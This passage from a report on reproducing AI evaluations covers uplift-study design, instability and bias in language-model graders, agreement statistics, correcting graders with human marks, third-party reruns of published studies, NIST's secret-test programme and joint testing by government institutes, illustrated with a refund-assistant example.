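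Researchers had already worked through many of the problems that guidance on uplift studies has to settle. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, based 33 guidelines on practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering.

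#### Design

Two teams that both measure "uplift" can be measuring different things. Kelly and colleagues found that RAND uses the word for any improvement in human performance, the UK AI Security Institute for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI for changes between model versions. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies conflate how well people use AI now with how well they will in a few years. A sound study of how well people use AI now can still mislead a company deciding whether to release a model that people will use for years.

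Many studies are too small to repeat reliably. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. If 110 participants are split evenly into two groups and about half succeed at the task, the standard error of the uplift is 9.5 percentage points. Even if another team repeated the study perfectly, the two estimates would differ by more than 26 points about one time in 20.

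Kelly and colleagues set a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, where most researchers use 0.05. The stricter level makes a lucky result less likely to pass as a discovery, but a study needs about 70% more participants to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. That is a large increase for a field that struggles to recruit 110 people. They also advise reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals, which requires no extra participants and would stop readers from treating a small study as decisive, even without the stricter level.

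The AI can also change during the study. If the supplier updates the model in week three, participants in weeks two and four receive different treatments. Both groups of researchers recommend using the same version throughout. This keeps the results comparable, though the model may be out of date by the time the study is published.

#### Controls

In studies that compare people with and without AI, the control group is often the weak point, because most of its members have a chatbot on their phone. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group then scores 45%, and the measured uplift is 15 points instead of 20. A second team that collects everyone's phones would measure 20 points and appear to contradict the first, although AI helped equally in both studies. Researchers therefore have to monitor whether participants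 follow the rules and report how many did not.

Help can also spread between groups. If the shop gave the assistant to half of its refund staff, those employees would pass on its tips to colleagues at the next desk. Kelly and colleagues advise randomising at the level where people influence each other, which here would mean assigning whole shifts. This makes the results less precise, because 40 employees assigned as eight shifts provide much less information than 40 assigned individually.

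Results also depend on how skilled participants are with AI, and that skill is rising. Training everyone beforehand makes two studies more alike, but trained participants may get more from the model than the public would. Testing skill before the study would let a second team check whether its participants are as skilled as the original ones.

#### Reporting

Paskov and colleagues note that published uplift studies often leave out key details of the method for safety reasons. Three of the 16 studies they discussed will probably never appear at all. Kelly and colleagues respond with four levels of openness, and want the strength of a study's claims to rise with the level it reaches:

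1. Disclosure: the researchers state whether they followed each open practice, such as registering their plan in advance, and how.
2. Sharing: they deposit the results of each practice, such as data and code, where others can get them.
3. Verification: an independent party confirms that the code runs, that it produces the reported numbers and that the plan predates the data.
4. Repeatability: other researchers redo the original analysis, try a different analysis of the same data, or collect new data on the same question.

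Level 3 is a realistic goal for studies of dangerous capabilities, because an auditor can check data that the public never sees. The checks within level 4 are more independent of each other than the numbering suggests. Rerunning the code can confirm the arithmetic, but gives little indication of whether new participants would produce the same result. Kelly and colleagues report that in the social and behavioural sciences, about half of published claims hold up with new data, and only about a third of reanalyses closely match the original result. Rerunning the code takes the least effort and is still worth doing, because about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors even in fields that require authors to share data and code.

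### When a language model does the marking

Human markers are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use a language model as the grader. In principle, this also removes the problem of recruiting the same people to repeat an evaluation, but a model can give the same answer different grades on different runs.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda et al., 2026) describes a system for testing models on business applications. In one test, models convert database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, and a language model judges the meaning of the result. At temperature zero, the judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of the items it marked repeatedly. Rounding errors, which make ordinary answers vary at temperature zero, could explain some of these changes, particularly for items on the border between a pass and a fail.

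Suppose the shop's grader changed 16.2% of its marks, or about 32, between two gradings of the same 200 answers. If changes in either direction were equally likely, most would cancel out, and the two scores would typically differ by about three percentage points. Two runs of the assistant typically differ by about the same amount because of its random choice of tokens. With both sources of variation, the shop's repeatability limit would rise from 5.9 points to about eight. Marks for individual questions would be less stable than the total, so a list of "questions the assistant gets wrong" would change noticeably from one grading to the next.

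The 16.2% comes from one judge on one task, and such a figure rises with the number of repeats, so it isn't a general error rate for model graders. Evaluators can measure their own grader's instability by having it mark the same saved answers several times. This takes less compute than rerunning the assistant, and it separates variation in the grader's marks from variation in the assistant's answers.

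Grynets and colleagues use model judges only for criteria that ordinary software can't compute. They checked 216 units of converted code against a real Oracle database and found that 108 were demonstrably correct. They warn that a system can report more successes than an independent check confirms. The shop can likewise use a program to compare the refunded amount with the amount owed, so that the grader judges only whether the explanation was clear.

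Some errors recur each time an evaluation is repeated. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that model graders tend to favour longer answers, answers from their own model family, and whichever of two answers they see first. It cites an earlier measurement that put the effect of position at 5 to 15 percentage points. If the shop compares two assistants and always shows the current one first, the current one will have the same unfair advantage in every repeat. The usual remedy is to grade each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes.

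### Measuring agreement between graders

To find out whether a grader can be trusted, evaluators compare its marks with those of a person. The obvious measure is the share of answers on which they agree, but two graders can agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The day-counting grader passed 140 of the assistant's 200 answers, and 40 of those would have misled the customer. Suppose the person who found them also agrees that the other 60 answers are wrong:

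| | Person: right | Person: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: right | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Grader: wrong | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The grader and the person agree on 160 of 200 answers, or 80%. The grader passes 70% of answers and the person passes 50%. If they marked independently, both would pass an answer 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of the time and both would fail it 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of the time, so chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

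This grader overstates the assistant's accuracy by 20 percentage points despite a kappa of 0.6, which people often describe as moderate or even substantial agreement. Evaluators should publish the table along with kappa because only the table shows that all 40 disagreements go in the same direction.

Kappa is most useful when nearly every answer is right, because graders can then agree often by chance. Suppose two graders each pass 190 of 200 answers and fail the other 10, with no overlap between their fails. They agree on 180 answers, or 90%, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. The graders have no shared idea of what makes an answer wrong, so they can't be relied on to find wrong answers, which is their purpose.

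Agreement statistics suit marking but not every kind of human judgement. For their interviews, Paskov and colleagues had two people label each transcript independently but did not calculate agreement, because they wanted to interpret what the experts said rather than measure it. That is a fair choice for a list of themes, but would be a poor one for a score that decides whether a product passes.

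### Correcting a model grader with human marks

If the grader's errors are measurable, the team can subtract them. Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 different refund questions, and a model grader passes 70% of the answers. Marking all 1,000 by hand would take staff too long, so they mark a random 100. In this sample, the grader passed 12 answers that staff failed, and failed two that staff passed. It was therefore too generous by a net ten answers in 100:

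corrected score = grader's score on all answers + average of (human mark − grader's mark) in the sample

The corrected estimate is 70% − 10% = 60%. Its standard error is about 3.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 67%, which excludes the uncorrected 70%. Using the 100 human marks alone would give a standard error of 4.9 points. Staff would have to mark about 170 answers to match the corrected estimate's precision without a grader.

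The gain depends on the quality of the grader. If the grader's marks differed from those of staff on half of the answers, the correction would add more noise than the grader removed, and the team should discard the grader's marks. The sample also has to be random, because staff who check only the answers that look doubtful will find unusually many errors, and the correction will be too large. The team needs a new sample whenever it changes the grader, the rubric or the version of the assistant, because each change can affect the kinds of mistakes the grader makes.

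The correction also makes results easier to reproduce. Suppose the engineer uses a stricter grader, which passes only 55% of the same 1,000 answers. The two raw scores differ by 15 points. If both teams correct their graders' scores with human marks based on the same rubric, both estimates should come out near 60%, because the human marks are a common reference. The choice of grader then mainly affects the precision of the estimates.

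That reference is only as reliable as the people who mark it. At least two of them should mark part of the sample independently. If they agree no better than chance, the team should rewrite the rubric before correcting anything.

### Are model graders more reproducible than people?

Over a few days, a model grader has clear advantages over a human one. It isn't affected by fatigue or memory of its earlier marks, and another team can give it exactly the same instructions. The judge that changed 16.2% of its verdicts is weak evidence against these advantages, because Grynets and colleagues give no matching figure for people. Two human experts might have disagreed on more or fewer items.

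Model judges do not always save money. In the same project, 1,802 calls to them cost more than twice as much as converting the files they judged. A team on a tight budget may therefore have each answer marked only once, and never learn how much its grader's marks vary.

Over several years, human marking can be easier to repeat than model grading. If the shop had used GPT-5 as its grader, the team couldn't mark new answers with it after OpenAI's planned shutdown of that model. A clear rubric for human markers would still work, even though different people would apply it. An open-weight grader avoids this problem if the team saves the weights, the prompt and the software. A team with a commercial grader can prepare by having the old and new graders mark the same saved answers while both are available. If the old grader gives 70% and the new one 66%, four percentage points of any later drop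 come from the change of grader.

Agreement between model graders can also be misleading because models share mistakes. Suppose the shop doesn't refund gift cards, but most shops do. The assistant wrongly tells a customer that she can return one. A grader without access to the shop's policy is likely to make the same mistake and pass the answer, and so is a second grader trained on similar text. The engineer could get the same score with either grader and conclude that the result was reliable. New staff might also make this mistake, but the shop's experienced staff would not.

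Choosing a grader from a different developer reduces the risk of favouritism, and Grynets and colleagues recommend it for comparisons between vendors. They acknowledge that the grader in their own chatbot test came from the same family as one of the models compared. Using a different developer does not protect against assumptions that all models pick up from the internet. Including the correct answer in the grader's instructions helps more, because the grader can then compare the response with that answer without relying on prior knowledge of the policy.

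The claim therefore holds for repeating a grading soon afterwards with the same model and a saved prompt. It doesn't cover repeating an evaluation years later, or whether the marks are right. The shop would do best to let a model mark everything and have staff mark a fresh random sample for each new version of the assistant. It should also keep all the answers staff have marked, so that it can test any replacement grader on them.

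## Having another party repeat the evaluation

The buyer could pay an outside laboratory to repeat the shop's evaluation of the refund assistant. Outsiders rarely check published AI scores this way, and most scores come without the details a second laboratory would need.

### What published results leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) searched a large collection of public results for missing details and conflicting scores. On 4 June 2026, the collection held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Thirty organisations had contributed them, through leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers. Sources often use different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", so the researchers' software had to match the names before it could compare results.

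Of the 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark (or part of one) and a metric that the software checked, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. The software required only the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agent benchmarks, it also required the name of the evaluation software, a plan for the run and the limits on it. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% of combinations and the temperature from 93.9%.

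A combination with both settings can still be impossible to rerun, because the check ignored the system prompt, the provider and most other entries in a good run record. In other ways, the 96.5% figure overstates the problem. The software counted a setting as missing if it was not in the database, even if the developer had published it elsewhere. Some current models also accept only one temperature, so omitting it loses no information. The figure shows how little information usually accompanies a score, not how many scores would change in a rerun.

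For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the collection had results from both the developer and an outsider. Outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers had filled in none. One possible reason is that outsiders more often use software that exports the settings automatically.

Reuel and colleagues also scored each benchmark's documentation against a list of 28 fields, such as its goals and known limitations. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, or three fields out of 28. The score depends mostly on whether the collection included a standard description of the benchmark, which other software had generated from papers and web pages. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. A low-scoring benchmark may therefore be well documented in a paper that the software never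 processed.

For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. That party was usually an outsider, such as a leaderboard. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, the highest share of any category, and for 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The 98.2% figure is probably a little too high, because the software sometimes treated two names for one benchmark as two benchmarks. In a sample of 200 benchmark names, it identified 77.4% correctly.

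When several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, the software flagged the group of scores if they differed by more than 5% of the metric's range (five points for a percentage). It flagged 94 of 181 groups (51.9%), but these groups are a small part of the collection and may not be typical. About 900 model-benchmark pairs had scores from several organisations, and only 7.2% of those pairs had a flagged difference, apparently because for most pairs the organisations had no metric in common.

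The threshold also doesn't account for chance. Two runs of the 200 refund questions by the same team would differ by more than five points about one time in ten. Other flags may come from comparing different models under the same name. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models with 1 billion to 90 billion parameters. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations, which chance cannot explain. The organisations' set-ups almost certainly differed, but missing settings make it hard to find out how.

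### Attempts to rerun published studies

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, went further and tried to run other people's experiments. They began with 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024, all with experiments on language models:

- 69 of the papers used OpenAI's models.
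- 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data.
- Five of the 18 had materials that the team could actually run.

The team reran each of the five studies up to 30 times, or until it had spent about $500, without asking the original researchers for help. It counted a published value as reproduced if it lay inside the range that covered 95% of the reruns. No study had every value reproduced. In two studies, most values fell inside the range, and in the other three, most or all fell outside.

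The widest gap was in a study of translating programs between programming languages. The original researchers reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs successfully, but 95% of the reruns fell between 46% and 55%. The researchers had not specified the version of GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues used a snapshot from June 2023. A different snapshot or differences in the software environment, which the team had to rebuild, could explain the gap. Another team therefore cannot get the published number from the published materials, though the number may have been correct when the researchers measured it. Nobody knows whether the results of the other 64 studies that used OpenAI's models would hold.

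Most of the obstacles had little to do with language models. Thirty-five of the 85 papers came without code or data, and another 15 came with too little to use. Even the 18 promising packages had missing scripts, unspecified software versions and ordinary coding errors. Retired models were the only obstacle specific to commercial language models, and they affected at least four studies. ACM's badges for sharing usable materials were unreliable. A year after the award, about half of the papers with a "reusable" badge did not meet its requirements.

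### A ranking that its author re-examined

A researcher with full access to a study's materials can still find that few of its conclusions hold up. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) audited a study of whether language models give consistent answers when they list the rules and conditions in a prompt. Sarkar sent each model the same prompts several times and measured the overlap between its lists, which is the number of entries in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If one list has ten entries and the next has eight of those plus two new ones, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. Average overlaps for eight models ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, which gave a neat ranking.

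Sarkar then checked seven claims and assumptions behind the study. To check the ranking, Sarkar drew 10,000 random samples from the 22 prompts and re-ranked the models for each one.

| Claim or assumption | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss:120b is the least consistent model | Held; it stayed last in 99% of the samples |
| minimax-m2.1 is the most consistent | Not supported; it stayed first in 68%, and its score came from only three prompts |
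| The ranking does not depend on how the author merged repeated measurements | Another reasonable rule changed the scores of four of the eight models |
| A known number of repeats gives a stable result | Results stabilised early in 50 or 80 of 98 cases, depending on how one reads an ambiguous tolerance |
| Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu are inaccessible | Withdrawn; the author's own software, which gave up after 60 seconds, is the likeliest cause |
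| A consistent list is a correct list | Not supported; ranking the models by correctness gave a different order |
| Somebody else can run the study again | No; the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models |

Only the first of the seven claims remained well supported. That proportion can't be generalized to other AI evaluations, because Sarkar audited a single small study and chose which claims to check. The audit is more useful for showing that ordinary problems in documentation can change results. An unrecorded rule for merging data and an ambiguous word in a setting's description each changed a headline result, even though the models' outputs stayed the same. A second laboratory following the written method could have made the other choice in both cases and got different results.

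Sarkar took the measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. The provider retired four of the eight ranked models on 15 July, and when Sarkar checked again on 17 August, ten of the 15 models mentioned in the study were gone. Sarkar concludes that nobody can run the study as specified. However, all eight ranked models were open, so another laboratory could run downloaded copies of the missing four. This repeat would be less exact because it would use a different service from the one Sarkar measured, but it would still be useful.

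### Obstacles and partial remedies

A laboratory can keep its own copy of an open-weight model, so retirement is mainly a problem for closed models. For those, the original team's raw outputs are the best substitute. Sarkar had saved 293 outputs and could recalculate most of the results without querying a model. A second laboratory can do the same and regrade the answers, but it can't run new prompts on a retired model.

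If a provider changes a model without announcing it, the second laboratory may not realise that it is testing a different version. The original team can save the model's answers to a few dozen short questions like Parikh's on the day of the run, so that the second laboratory can compare them with the answers it gets.

A laboratory can save money by repeating only part of an evaluation. One repetition of the translation experiment cost Angermeir and colleagues about $30, even with only one of the original study's five datasets and two source languages, and they stopped after 15 repetitions. But a partial repeat is less sensitive. If a laboratory reruns 50 randomly chosen refund questions once, the repeatability limit rises from 5.9 points to about 12, so the laboratory would notice only a large fault.

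Researchers often publish code without a licence, which leaves others with no clear right to share a corrected version. Angermeir and colleagues avoided this problem by releasing software that downloads the original code and applies their corrections. This works only while the original is online, and the repository of one paper with an ACM badge had already expired.

Websites and tools can change between runs. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) adapted tasks from public benchmarks for AI agents. Some tasks had relied on websites, and others on a language model that imitated the agent's tools and could reply differently to the same action each time. The team replaced both with simple, handwritten simulated tools, which made the tasks much easier to repeat but somewhat less realistic.

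Hazardous questions need restricted access. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI built it with NIST's AI centre and tested about 30 models, the best of which got roughly 67% right. Scale AI withholds the data, so an outside laboratory would need permission to repeat the test. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that NIST's centre is also working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential. Such methods might let a laboratory run a test without reading the questions, but it could not then judge their quality.

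Public questions can leak into the training data of later models and affect their test results. A repeat on the same dated model avoids this problem because its training is over, unless the model can search the web. Suppose the shop publishes its 200 questions and keeps 100 similar ones secret. If a new model gets 85% on the published questions and 72% on the secret ones, chance would not easily explain the gap, and the model was probably trained on the published set.

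### Secret tests and NIST's AITE programme

Keeping every question secret prevents this kind of leakage but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme launched in July 2026 that uses secret data, illustrates this conflict. Under the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), data providers submit a dataset that others can't see and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests on all the datasets with the same metrics. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests.

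NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tasks. In 641 trials, a model classifies images from quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons. In 10,000 trials, it judges whether a set of genetic variants has been identified correctly, and in 3,000 it decides whether video frames show a public safety emergency. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

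Outsiders see the task, the metric, the score and its uncertainty. By August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for one unnamed example model. On the genetics test, the model's average error rate was 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.549 to 0.572. This metric gives equal weight to the rates of the two kinds of error. If it is their mean, as the name suggests, random guessing would score about 0.5, so the model did slightly worse than chance.

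The model may be bad at the task and lean towards the wrong answer, the images may be unclear, or some labels may be wrong. A geneticist could probably find out which by reading 50 of the items, but only NIST and the data provider have them. The narrow interval doesn't help, because it reflects the number of trials and would be just as narrow if a tenth of the labels were wrong.

NIST's neutrality protects against a developer who chooses questions that favor its model or trains on the answers, but not against NIST's own mistakes. The data provider could repeat a test on its own computers, which would check NIST's software but not the provider's labels. It would be better for NIST to give a second laboratory a random sample of the items under a confidentiality agreement and have that laboratory's experts label them again.

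For data that is not sensitive, NIST could also retire some items each year and publish them with the models' answers. Anyone could then check part of an old result, while the remaining items stayed secret. To prove that it had not swapped any items, NIST would publish each item's digital fingerprint, a code that changes if anyone alters the item, before testing. But somebody would have to keep writing new items. Some data providers also join because they don't want to publish their data at all, so the second laboratory is the only realistic option for them.

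### When several institutes test the same model

Government institutes have compared their results directly, much as testing laboratories do. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (since renamed), describes a late-2024 pilot in which institutes in Singapore, the UK and the US all tested the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

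| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K, after corrections (% correct) | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, %) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples for GSM8K and asked it to reason step by step, so they expected similar scores. To find out why the scores differed, they shared their code and read the transcripts together. They had used different limits on the length of the reasoning and different software to extract the final answer. Once they aligned these, the standard deviation of the three results fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

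The UK's score, reported as 94.8 ± 0.6, stayed about 1.5 points below the other two. The 0.6 matches the standard error for a random sample of 1,319 questions, the size of GSM8K's test set. But all three institutes tested on GSM8K, so this error should largely cancel out when they compare scores, and the gap could be real. The UK's score might be lower because Singapore and the US had used the same eight worked examples and the UK apparently had not.

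On SQuAD2.0, each institute deliberately wrote its own prompts. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, and its score was more than nine points higher than the UK's. The UK measured what the model does with basic instructions, while the US came closer to measuring what it can do with good ones, so neither institute made a mistake. A reader who saw only "Llama 3.1 405B on SQuAD2.0" would think the two results conflicted.

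A second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, on AI agents, had two parts that compared quite different things.

In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests and the other countries translated tasks and marked the results, so this was mostly a comparison of markers. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two language models used as graders disagreed with human markers on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and were usually more lenient. Seah and colleagues note that the human markers could see the models' verdicts. Some may have accepted verdicts they would not have reached alone, so the true disagreement could be higher.

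In the cybersecurity part, three teams, from the UK, Australia and the EU, first ran two hacking benchmarks with the same settings: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then varied different settings. The shared starting point let each team compare a change with its own earlier results. Without it, nobody could tell the effect of a higher temperature, for example, from the effect of a different team running the test.

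One model's accuracy fell as the temperature rose, while the other's hardly changed. Two laboratories that used different temperatures could agree about one model and disagree about the other. Doubling the token limit made almost no difference to either model. The models also ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. If every laboratory copies a faulty environment, their scores may agree but all be too low.

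### How to judge whether two results agree

The two parties should decide what will count as agreement before the repeat evaluation starts. They can compare scores, rankings or conclusions, and they may agree on one but not another.

For scores, the usual test is whether chance and normal variation between laboratories could explain the difference between the original and repeated results. Angermeir and colleagues used a test based on the spread of the reruns, and their results show a weakness of relying on such a test alone. In a study of finding security flaws in code, one measure ranged from 50% to 82% across the reruns, so the published 75.2% passed. In a study of software logs, a published score of 0.881 failed because the reruns clustered between 0.896 and 0.902. Most users would say the second result was reproduced better. It therefore makes sense to set a second threshold, the largest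 difference that would not matter for the decision.

Rankings suit a buyer choosing between systems. They often stay the same when two evaluations differ in a way that affects every system equally, such as a stricter grader. But when two systems are nearly level, a single question can reverse their order. The parties should count a reversal as disagreement only if at least one of them had good evidence for its order. By that rule, a second laboratory could rank the systems in the middle of Sarkar's table differently without contradicting it.

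Readers care most about a study's conclusions, but repeating an evaluation tests a conclusion only if the result could contradict it. In a study of writing search patterns from plain descriptions, Angermeir and colleagues could not reproduce most of the scores, but they saw the same trends, such as better performance with ten attempts than with one. That trend was almost guaranteed, because ten attempts include the first. A real test came from another study, which had found that adding certain information to the prompt helped a model summarise code. In the reruns, which may have used a newer version of the model, the method still helped slightly with Java but made the results worse for Python and PHP.

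### Does 64% contradict 70%?

Suppose the buyer's laboratory follows the shop's run record, asks the 200 questions once and marks 128 answers correct, or 64%. The shop's single run gave 70%.

The two results, 70% and 64%, differ by six points. Two runs by the same team should usually differ by less than 5.9 points, so the gap would be slightly suspicious if the shop had produced both results. The reproducibility limit for two laboratories was 8.2 points, so the 64% does not contradict the 70%. It is not strong confirmation either, because the limit assumes a laboratory effect that nobody has measured, and because a run with the reasoning turned off, which gave 62%, would also have fallen within the limit.

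The laboratory can learn more by comparing results question by question. Two runs with the same set-up should give different marks on about 36 questions, roughly 18 in each direction. A drop of six points might mean that 24 answers went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. If the 24 are scattered across the policy, chance is a reasonable explanation. If 15 of them concern gift cards, the laboratory should check whether its policy search returns the gift card page.

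It could also run the questions four more times and ask the shop to do the same. If the averages stayed at 70% and 64%, the random choice of tokens could no longer explain the 6-point gap, because the repeatability limit for averages of five runs is only 2.7 points, so something in the two set-ups would have to differ. The gap would still be just inside the reproducibility limit of 6.2 points, but that only means laboratories might often differ this much. The two teams should share their code and transcripts and look for the cause, as the three institutes did with GSM8K.

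If the laboratory had written 200 new questions of the same kind, the difference between the two question sets would add to the variation. The limit for single runs would then be almost 11 points, so a six-point gap would be unremarkable.

The ranking could change even though the scores agree. If a rival assistant scored 67% in both evaluations, the shop would rank its own assistant first and the laboratory would rank the rival first. With one run each, neither has enough evidence to choose between the assistants.

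The buyer's conclusion should depend on the claim being tested. The shop's target was 85%, and both results fall far below it, so the shop and the laboratory agree that the assistant is not ready for customers. Neither result would settle a claim that the assistant answers at least two thirds of these questions correctly. The shop's result is above that threshold and the laboratory's is below it, but both are within their margins of error, about four points each.
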